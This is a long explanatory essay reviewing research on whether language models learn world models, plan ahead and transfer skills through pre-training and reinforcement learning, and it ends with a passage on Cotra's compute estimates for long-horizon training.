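A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change. The best-known evidence that learning to predict can produce one comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves, such as "D3, C5, F6", without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The network still developed an internal picture of which pieces were where, as *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) recounts. When researchers edited this picture, the network's moves changed to match, which showed that it was using the picture to choose them.

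In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding test. If a network represents Othello games as board positions, it should also use those positions when it learns a new task. The researchers created small tasks in which the answer depended only on the position of the pieces. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a network that relies on positions should give the same answer after each sequence. A transformer trained on Othello did so 70.3% of the time, no better than the 70.8% for one with no Othello training.

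Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned models to write out the board. Even when a model got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the real one. This suggests that the models had learned just enough about the position to predict the next move. Such a model would not distinguish two boards with the same legal moves, even if a player would consider one nearly lost.

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The simulations all used Newton's law, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They then fine-tuned the model to predict this force and searched for the formula that best described its answers. On five samples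 of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A model given the true positions, speeds and masses recovered the correct law every time.

Some of this failure, which looks like strong evidence for separate tricks, was due to how the model received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own symbol. The symbols gave the untrained network no information about which bins were next to each other. It had to learn which positions were close together, and it never did so accurately enough to calculate a distance.

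Liu and colleagues gave a transformer ordinary numerical coordinates instead and added noise during training to make it robust to its own errors. When given the last 100 positions, it still didn't learn Newton's law. It worked out the shape of the ellipse and continued along it, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. It calculated forces when given only the last two positions. The table shows how accurately Liu and colleagues could read each quantity from the network's internal state, where 1 is a perfect match.

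| Positions the model could see | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Kepler's ellipses are also a general method, since they work for any planet around any sun. The model that used them made better long-range predictions than the one that used forces. But an ellipse doesn't help predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway through an orbit, while Newton's laws do. Learning to predict taught the model the most useful regularity in its data, which was the shape of the orbits and not the forces that cause them.

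This resembles the worry that a model might learn from the web what finished projects look like, but not how people made decisions along the way. The analogy is loose, though, because web text, unlike lists of planetary positions, contains arguments about causes. Liu and colleagues also didn't show that their force-calculating model could use forces in new tasks, because they only read out its internal state.

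Pre-training can also teach a general skill unevenly. In 2025, researchers tested language models on finding a word in a text and reporting the word before or after it. The models were better at reporting the word after. Both directions should be equally easy in a list such as "Lima, Oslo, Cairo", but a model that learns by predicting the next word gets much more practice at going forwards. Targeted fine-tuning removed the difference on tasks that, according to theory, a transformer can learn to do on inputs of any length. Pre-training on vast amounts of text hadn't overcome the limit on tasks where theory gave no such guarantee. An uneven skill can therefore reflect either a gap in training that a developer can fix quite easily or a limit of the model's design.

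### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when writing rhyming couplets, even though it writes one word at a time. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The concept of a rabbit was already active before the model wrote the first word of that line. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model ended the line with "habit" when the researchers suppressed this concept, and with "jaguar" when they suppressed the representation of the rhyming sound.

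The model had chosen how a line would end and then written the line to lead there. Nobody had designed it to do this. Networks that play games also look ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises work on a chess program that represents good moves up to three turns ahead (counting each player's turn separately), and on an agent that represents all the pushes needed to solve a box-moving puzzle. But those systems learned to win games, so they don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

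Other language models plan rhymes less clearly. Ma and Rui studied models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In the larger models, they could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, the second line then took the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, including a Llama with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models kept referring back to the last word of the first line.

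*What's the plan?* (2026) nevertheless reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Its definition requires a model to represent the rhyme by the end of the first line and to choose words in the second that lead up to it. A model could do this while still getting the rhyme from the last word, so the two results may not conflict. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict definition, under which the planned word must affect the words before it. The paper finds that some models meet this definition in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" comes next, but that even large models seldom plan far ahead.

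All of these plans are very short. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. Ma and Rui also tried to predict upcoming words in ordinary text from the models' internal states, and at a distance of eight tokens their predictions were no better than guesses based only on how common each word was. A model's internal state might still represent the general direction of a paragraph without specifying its words. For a longer task, such as a three-month project, a model can write down its plan instead of holding it in its internal state. The rhymes show that predicting text can teach a model to choose a goal and work towards it, but they are weak evidence about whether it can keep doing so for months.

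### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If general methods replace memorised ones quite abruptly, as in some experiments with small models, we might expect larger models to gain new abilities abruptly too. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported many such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On tasks that test these abilities, performance stays close to chance as models grow, then climbs steeply at a size nobody had predicted.

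Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump. For example, a model adding two four-digit numbers may get more digits right as it grows. If a tester gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up, but the same answers show steady progress if the tester counts wrong characters. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, add that Schaeffer's team could also produce apparently emergent abilities in image models by choosing a suitable score.

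*Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this with learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The essay accepts Schaeffer's point but argues that not all emergence is a mirage, because many real tasks also have a threshold for success, such as writing a proof, which is invalid if any step is false.

If one mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes k steps with probability pᵏ. The table shows six imaginary models, each making half as many mistakes as the one before.

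| Model | Accuracy on one step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6% | less than 0.01% |
| B | 80% | 11% | less than 0.01% |
| C | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| D | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| E | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| F | 98.75% | 88% | 53% |

Someone who tested only models A, B and C on the 50-step task would probably conclude that the models couldn't do it and weren't getting closer. Yet model F, three improvements later, succeeds more than half the time, although each improvement was the same kind as the earlier ones. If a task has k steps and the error rate per step is ε, the chance of success is roughly e^(−kε). The steep part of the curve is therefore around ε = 1/k, or 2% for a 50-step task.

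A tester who knows the number of steps and the error rate can predict the jump. But for many tasks, nobody knows how to divide the work into steps until someone has done it. For this reason, according to *Emergent abilities and grokking*, some surprises will probably remain even if researchers can predict a model's average error exactly. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model can't correct them, and neither is quite true of long projects.

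A sudden jump therefore doesn't show that a model has just discovered a general method, since model F does exactly what model A does, only more reliably. A model can also be changing while its score stays flat. In what is called grokking, a network that learns division on a small set of numbers gets the training examples right first and new examples right only much later. In a related experiment on a different mathematical task, a network's score improved abruptly even though the relevant weights had been changing gradually all along. Grokking networks memorise first and generalise later, the reverse of the order Wurgaft's team found with urns, so more training doesn't always make a model more general.

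Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make the broader complaint that no result could disprove the claim that new abilities will keep emerging. The claim doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what point, so its supporters can always say that the next model will be large enough. By contrast, the claim that larger models predict text better is easy to test. Anyone who expects planning to emerge from prediction could make that claim testable too by naming a task and a model size in advance.

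### Whether strong models are strong at everything

If models had a single general ability, those that did well on one test should do well on others, and to a large extent they do. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability index, which makes sense only because the scores mostly rise and fall together.

A collection of separate skills could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills, and three models have learned 300, 600 and 900 of them at random. Any two tests that each draw on 100 skills will almost certainly rank the models in the same order, even if the tests have no skill in common. Larger models trained on more data could likewise have learned more separate skills. A common factor in the scores shows that whatever makes models better improves many skills at once, but not that learning one skill helps with another.

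Different tests may also depend on the same component. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave leading models interactive puzzles of the kind websites use to keep out bots. The models clicked and dragged accurately, but 57.1% of their failures came from misreading the picture. On puzzles that required mentally turning or folding an object, misreading caused 35 of 63 failures, so many attempts failed before the spatial reasoning began. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and misreading accounted for 39 of Gemini's 56 additional failures. Reading pictures more accurately would raise a model's score on many such tests without improving its reasoning.

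Even within vision, a strong model's abilities can be uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 and tied for first in three. Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max led outright in five, and Seed-Evolving in two. The best model overall is therefore usually the best at a given ability, but GPT-6 Astra was behind Qwen at recognising colours.

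Models that can help prove famous theorems also fail at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions, including how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and could solve every group at least some of the time. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all four variants, the average fell to 85.8%. The best model scored 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

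Some of this drop would occur even if mistakes were random, because a model that answers 97% of questions correctly would then get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The pattern of mistakes is more informative, because 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. Giving models more time to reason also helped much less with pictures than with text. A general method of reasoning should have helped with both, unless the model had misread the picture, as in *TuringSpace*.

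Uneven performance doesn't rule out general ability, because people perform unevenly too. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models about the positions of objects, including what would change if one of them moved. People correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relative position, such as which object was closer, but only 71.3% of questions that depended on a precise distance. When asked about a move, they also tended to answer as if nothing had moved. Few would conclude from these results that people have no general understanding of space. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% on relative position and 85.6% on precise distance, though the comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions.

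## Whether reinforcement learning on some tasks improves others

Nobody can build an environment for every job, so anyone who expects RL to turn a language model into a general planner has to assume that practice at some tasks makes the model better at others. Ruthenis expects little such improvement, while Mechanize expects a great deal once the environments are varied enough. Researchers usually test this by training a model on one kind of task and comparing its scores on other kinds before and after. The results vary a lot between models, so a single success or failure is weak evidence.

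### Practising mathematics

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning (RL) to train two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. The models wrote 16 answers to each problem. For comparison, the researchers trained fresh copies of both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They then gave every version 4 mathematics tests and 14 others. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

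| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after RL | Qwen after imitation | Gemma before | Gemma after RL | Gemma after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| ACPBench (actions and plans) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
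| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |

After RL, Qwen improved on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on only 4. Often one model's score rose while the other's fell, even though both had trained on the same problems. On questions about actions and plans, for example, Qwen gained 12 points and Gemma lost 4. One reason may be that Google had already fine-tuned the Gemma model to follow instructions, while the Qwen model had only been through pre-training and so probably had more easy improvements left to make.

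Some of these changes have little to do with reasoning. Qwen's largest gain was on CoQA, where it started far below GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that is unlikely to be better at reading. The score depends on matching words, so Qwen may have understood the passages but answered in the wrong form. The same problem may explain some of the worst results for imitation. Both imitation-trained models scored 0.0 on one science test, but Qwen had gained 14 points on another, GPQA-Diamond, so a loss of scientific knowledge is unlikely to explain its zero.

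Qwen scored nearly twice as high on contest mathematics after imitation training as after RL. But imitation lowered Qwen's scores on 10 of the 14 other tests and Gemma's on all 14, while RL did less damage to these scores.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on the same mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems. As one would expect, it scored higher on programming contest problems than the copy trained on mathematics alone (30.2% compared with 23.6%). It also scored higher on AIME 2024 (46.2% compared with 33.1%) and on actions and plans (72.1% compared with 66.1%). A little variety in training therefore helped with more than programming, although the ToolUse score fell slightly further than after mathematics alone.

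Cheng and colleagues tried to predict how far such gains would go by fitting curves to scores from the first 200 steps of training. When they continued training to step 350, the curves predicted the mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

### How a preference for one strategy spreads

To explain why the same training helps on one task and hurts on another, Cheng and colleagues treat each answer as two choices. The model first picks a strategy z for the problem x, then uses it to produce an answer y:

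π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here π is the probability that the model makes a given choice. In this simplified picture, RL on a training problem x₁ changes the choice of strategy on a new problem x′ as follows:

new π(z | x′) ∝ old π(z | x′) × [new π(z | x₁) / old π(z | x₁)]ᶜ

The exponent c measures how much the two problems overlap in the model's internal representation. If c is zero, training on x₁ has no effect on x′. With many training problems, each contributes one such factor, and these factors multiply.

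Suppose a model is equally likely to solve an algebra problem by deriving the answer or by trying cases, and RL raises derivation to 90%. On a new problem with c = 0.5, the model chose derivation 30% of the time before RL. The new weights are 0.3 × 1.8^0.5 ≈ 0.40 for derivation and 0.7 × 0.2^0.5 ≈ 0.31 for trying cases, so it now chooses derivation 56% of the time. If derivation works on the new problem, the algebra training has helped. If only trying cases works, the model now picks the right strategy 44% of the time instead of 70%, even though it is still just as good at trying cases.

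RL strengthens every strategy that leads to a correct answer and largely preserves the model's earlier preferences among them, while imitation strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations. This may be why imitation harmed Gemma more than Qwen. The demonstrations came from a larger model related to Qwen, so they probably suited Qwen better.

The theory assumes a fixed set of strategies and training problems that don't overlap, so it can explain the direction of a change better than its size. Some direct evidence supports it. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it.

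A model may also abandon a good strategy when problems get harder, as Pang and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 203 could come from 203, 708 or 253, among others. A solver can work out the possibilities digit by digit (the input's first digit must be 2 or 7), or it can guess whole strings and check each one.

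RL taught the model to derive its answers. It did so 85% of the time and got about 90% right, even on functions it had not trained on. But on three of four harder sets of puzzles, it used derivation less than half the time and often kept guessing strings until it ran out of tokens. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when the puzzles only asked for more answers, but fell to 6% on functions that change the length of the string.

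Adding puzzles with exactly one answer to the training mix nearly doubled the model's use of derivation on harder puzzles and made it much more accurate. This is surprising, because the new puzzles resembled the harder tests less than the old ones did. Pang and Wang explain it by how much information each step of reasoning provides. There are a million six-digit strings, so finding the right one takes about 20 bits of information. Working out one digit rules out nine-tenths of the strings, which provides 3.3 bits, while a wrong guess rules out only one string. When a puzzle has only one answer, each deduction is more certain, so RL is more likely to reinforce it. A developer choosing training environments should therefore consider which habits the environments reward as well as how closely they resemble the eventual job.

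### Skills learned separately

Long projects combine many skills, and laboratories might hope to teach these one at a time. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using data structures, the ways programs organise information. A single-skill task might ask a model to insert a number into a list. A combined task might ask it to insert a number, delete one, then insert another, with a reward only if the final list is right.

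Researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on single-skill tasks and another on combined tasks. Single-skill training barely improved performance on combined tasks, especially when the model had to alternate between insertion and deletion, but combined training improved performance on both kinds of task. Two other models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on tasks that mixed insertion and deletion, as did Qwen in a small experiment on calling software tools.

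The study gives a mathematical reason:

P(failure on a combined task) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single steps like those in training, and C measures how poorly the training covered the situations that arise in combined tasks. C is at least the number of steps, so even with perfect coverage, an error rate of 1% guarantees only that the model will fail at most 10% of ten-step tasks. Coverage is rarely perfect, because a list that has been changed several times may look unlike any list in single-step training.

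If a mistake in the first step of a combined task always ruins the final answer, a model that does well on such tasks must usually get the first step right.

Combined training still helped when He and colleagues changed the data but kept the skills the same, for example by making a graph denser. It helped much less when a task needed something new. A model that had learned to build search trees from single numbers gained little at building them from points in two dimensions, while training on the two-dimensional task itself helped much more. Presenting a familiar tree problem as patients booking clinic appointments also limited the benefit. Each model had only 30 steps of RL, so longer training might have achieved more.

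These results support part of Patel's complaint about teaching office software one program at a time. A laboratory that trains a model on spreadsheets and email separately may still have to train it on tasks that involve both. Training on the combined tasks should also improve the separate skills.

### Whether RL creates abilities or brings them out

If RL only makes a model better at choosing among the strategies it already has, pre-training limits what RL can achieve. Byrnes takes roughly this position. Others believe RL can teach a model to do things it couldn't do before.

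Researchers test this by letting a model answer the same question many times. A model that solves a problem with probability R on each attempt solves it at least once in N attempts with probability

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − R)ᴺ

If a model solves a problem even once in a thousand attempts before RL, it already has the ability in some sense, and RL could make it more reliable. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RL solved more problems than the original models when both had a few attempts, but fewer when both had many. Mingjie Liu and colleagues, however, found that longer RL could increase the range of problems a model solved.

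Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. The table shows the percentage of problems their models solved before and after RL on mathematics, with one attempt and 1,024 attempts. BoxNet is a puzzle that was very hard for both models.

| Model and test | 1 attempt, before | 1 attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
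| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences at 1,024 attempts on those tests come from two problems. The BoxNet gains are more convincing. But neither a gain nor a loss at 1,024 attempts proves that RL created or destroyed an ability. Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves the first 40% of the time and the second 0.5%, so with 1,024 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If RL raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average score on one attempt rises from about 20% to 45%, while the score with 1,024 attempts drops from nearly 100% to 50%.

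Now suppose RL raises the model's success rate on the second problem from 0.01% to 1%. The original model had a 10% chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts, and the trained one is almost certain to. The ability looks new, although the original model could already solve the problem once in 10,000 attempts. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this: when a model gets N attempts at each problem, the result depends mainly on the problems it solves about once in N attempts.

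Models can also reach correct answers by luck. On GPQA-Diamond, the original Qwen model solved every problem within 1,024 attempts, as would be expected from guessing on a multiple-choice test. Counting only answers with sound reasoning would be fairer and can change the comparison.

Comparing the models' strategies is also inconclusive. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained Qwen model used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a much faster method. However, a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

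Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. A paper by He and colleagues cites work by Lifan Yuan's team in which RL taught a model to apply one string function to the output of another. The model already knew each function but had to learn to combine them. Someone could reasonably call this a new skill or a better use of old ones.

Each attempt at a long project is slow and expensive, so RL is practical only if the original model succeeds often enough. If it succeeded once in a million attempts, RL would in practice have nothing to reinforce, even if the ability was "already there". Training on other tasks could help by raising the success rate before training on the project begins.

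### Agents in unfamiliar environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in five environments: an online shop, a search engine, a simulated household, a crafting game and a grid world. Unlike mathematics problems, these environments require a model to act, see what happens and adjust. The researchers divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard by how often the 7B model succeeded before training.

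Training on easy tasks improved performance on hard tasks in the same environment. The 7B model's score rose from 17.4% to 77.5% on hard shopping tasks and from 21.4% to 89.7% on hard household tasks. Its score on hard search questions rose less, from 10.4% to 21.1%.

The 7B model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained but only 3.4 in the others, although it improved in 15 of the 20 pairs of training and test environments. The gains transferred best between environments that reward the same habits. After training with the search engine, the model's shopping score rose from 28.6% to 47.1% because it had learned to search for the key details instead of pasting in the whole request.

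Training in the grid world lowered the shopping score to 10.3%. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. Agents trained elsewhere also lost track of the situation, which accounted for 21.9% of their failures in the shop, compared with 4.3% for agents trained in the shop. This would be a serious weakness in a long project, where there is far more to keep track of.

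In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in the same shop and household environments, a simulated science laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. They first fine-tuned the model on example attempts, because otherwise it could hardly do the science tasks. They then trained it with RL in one environment at a time. The table shows success rates in per cent.

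| RL in | Household | Shop | Sokoban | Science laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No environment | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Science laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training in any one of the four environments made the model worse in the other three, so "better transfer" here means a smaller loss. Household tasks resemble laboratory tasks much more than Sokoban does, yet the model kept more of its laboratory skill after training on Sokoban than after training on household tasks. It kept slightly more still after training on shopping tasks. Sokoban's advantage over household tasks disappeared when Liu and colleagues doubled the amount of training, which left the laboratory score at 9.7%.

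Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the environments that would predict the losses, and settled on two:

- **Richness of state information** is how much the model has to read before each action. They measured it by the average length of the environment's descriptions, which was about 3,100 characters for Sokoban and the shop, 2,850 for the laboratory and 1,570 for the household.
- **Planning complexity** is how hard it is to put together a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They measured it by the average number of actions per attempt, and counted each failure as 50, the maximum. The averages were 44.0 for Sokoban, 43.5 for the laboratory, 42.0 for the household and 33.9 for the shop.

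Sokoban and the laboratory are fairly high on both measures, and training on them did the least damage overall. The shop requires little planning, and the household gives the model little to read. But many other properties could explain a ranking of just four environments, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The planning measure combines length with difficulty, so a short task that the model always fails would get the maximum score of 50.

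Training on household tasks raised the 7B Qwen model's shopping score from 28.6% to 34.3% but lowered Llama's from 38.3% to 30.5%. Llama had already been trained on shopping tasks, so it may have had more shopping ability to lose. As with Qwen and Gemma in mathematics, we can't safely predict one model's result from another's.

### What makes transfer more likely

Transfer works best when habits strengthened in training also help on the new task. It works worst when the task needs a skill that training never covered, or when the new setting lacks help that training provided, such as a list of valid actions. Researchers have found several ways to make transfer more likely.

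One way to improve transfer is to add irrelevant detail to the training tasks. To test whether richness, the first of their two predictors, matters, Liu and colleagues inserted distracting text into the descriptions during training, such as a mention of a monitor in the household showing a shopping page. The model then had to work out what was relevant. Training in the shop without distractions lowered the model's household score from 21.9% to 17.0%, while training there with them raised it to 25.8%. On average, adding distractions improved scores in unfamiliar environments by a third when the model trained in the shop, but by only 6% to 7% when it trained in Sokoban or the household. These results support the idea that richness matters, though nobody has tested planning complexity in the same way.

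Writing out its reasoning before each action also helped the model in most cases. Without this step, the household-trained model still reached 73.2% on household tasks, but its shopping score fell from 30.5% to 1.0%. It had probably learned quick reactions that worked only on household tasks.

Fine-tuning the model on examples from an environment before RL protected its performance there but could hurt it elsewhere. After RL in the shop, for instance, its household score fell by 22% with household examples and by 58% without them. But its score on Sokoban, which the examples left out, fell by 36% after the fine-tuning and rose by 2% without it. A developer who doesn't know what jobs a model will do should therefore include as many kinds of examples as possible.

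Training a model in one environment after another may do little harm to what it learned earlier. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on shopping and then on crafting, its shopping score hardly changed, and its crafting score was slightly higher than after training on crafting alone. The order of training affected performance in unfamiliar environments. Starting with the grid world, which gives plenty of guidance, and then training on the less forgiving search engine worked better than the reverse.

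An agent may also fail in a new environment because it isn't used to the tools or instructions there. The instructions, tools and procedures around a model are called its harness. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of five harness components, such as the names of the tools and the way the model keeps its history, which gave 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained models with 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different components appeared equally often, and compared them with models given the same amount of training in a single harness.

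With unfamiliar combinations of the components, Qwen3-4B scored 52.8% after training with 18 harnesses and 37.3% after training with one. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which neither version had used, the scores were 45.4% and 39.0%. On a harder test of professional work in Claude Code, training with 18 harnesses raised the score from 6.8% to 14.8%, while training with one lowered it to 5.8%. A larger model scored almost the same in the original harness whether it had trained with varied harnesses (59.6%) or only that one (59.8%).

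More variety wasn't always better. With the same amount of training, using all 243 harnesses worked less well than using the selected 18, and so did using 18 chosen at random. The results are good evidence that varied practice makes a model less dependent on particular tools. They are weaker evidence that it helps with unfamiliar subjects, because the training tasks all involved working on files in a folder.

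In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to use a very general tool, a simple virtual computer or "sandbox". The models answered questions about news, fiction, school tests and other ordinary documents. They had to find these documents in a set of files that included irrelevant ones, and they could write and run programs.

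Before training in the sandbox, Qwen3-4B scored 32.5% on mathematics with the sandbox and 46.0% without it. After training, it scored 53.3% with the sandbox, and its chemistry score rose from 49.3% to 63.3%. Training on the same material without a sandbox hardly improved its mathematics in the sandbox. Much of the gain clearly came from learning to use the computer, since the model's average number of turns per task fell from 23.7 to 7.0. But some of the benefit was more general, because its mathematics score without the sandbox also rose, to 51.0%, and it checked its own work more often.

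A 30-billion-parameter model that was already good with computers gained 12 points on long documents in the sandbox but only about 1 in mathematics, and got slightly worse at following instructions. Its software repair score rose from 45.0% to 48.0%, even though the training didn't target programming. Surge AI has also reported that training on office work improved coding, but as a data vendor it benefits if laboratories believe such training has wide effects. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training on software repair improved other tasks less than training on documents or mathematics did, so programming isn't necessarily the best source of general skills.

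None of these agent experiments trained a model in more than five environments, while Mechanize has thousands in mind. Most attempts were also short, with a limit of 50 actions or fewer in the studies of shops and households.

The models were also small, with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. That is far fewer than GPT-3, and the largest uses only about 3 billion for each token. Larger models might transfer more, as they did from English text to Python, but these results show no clear trend. In unfamiliar environments, the 3B and 7B models that Xi and colleagues trained gained 3.3 and 3.4 points. In one set of experiments by Bai and colleagues, varied harnesses added an average of 9.2 points for the 4B model and 5.5 for the 30B model, which had started with higher scores.

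## How much long-task training would be needed: a worked estimate

If skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to projects lasting months, developers may have to train models on the projects themselves. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation that would take. TAI stands for transformative AI, which here means AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster.

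### Cotra's formula

Training computation = F × H × K · P^α

- F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra's central guess was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain.
- P is the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴.
- K · P^α is the number of data points the model needs. With α around 0.8, a model ten times larger needs about six times as many.
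- H is the effective horizon length, the seconds of experience behind each data point.

"Experience" here is measured at a human pace, though a computer could get through a year of it in hours. The estimate is proportional to the horizon, H, so lengthening H from one minute to one day multiplies the training needed by 1,440.

Cotra applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She set H at one hour and guessed that the model would need at least 3 billion parameters, which would put it somewhere between a bee and a mouse. By her formula, it would have to play about 60 billion hour-long games. That would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations and would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so Cotra wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

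### Seconds, hours or years

H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She thought values from one second to several years were plausible and divided this range into three cases.

| Case | Range of H | Median H | Operations to train (median) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
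| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |

She gave the other 35% to estimates that don't use these cases, such as the lifetime anchor, and to the possibility that all of her estimates were too low. For comparison, training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations.

The short case assumes that the model learns mostly through prediction. Cotra's example is a model that handles customer service calls. It would learn from general text, then call transcripts, and finally people's ratings of its answers. A call may last several minutes, but much of what the model has to learn is how to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with every word. Cotra thought models trained this way could automate more than 5% of paid work, or at least make it much more efficient.

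The long case starts from how slowly neural networks learn. Professional players of the video game StarCraft train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 years of play. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new jobs about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, so it would have to emerge from training, a process called meta-learning. Humans' own learning method evolved through selection among animals whose generations typically lasted months or years. A developer might likewise have to give two similar models a year of experience to tell which learns better. Cotra imagined agents competing and cooperating in simulated worlds for several years at a time.

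She considered the medium case the most likely because several shortcuts might make H a hundred or a thousand times shorter:

- People can reward behaviour that usually pays off later. Parents praise a child for brushing her teeth without waiting ten years to count the fillings.
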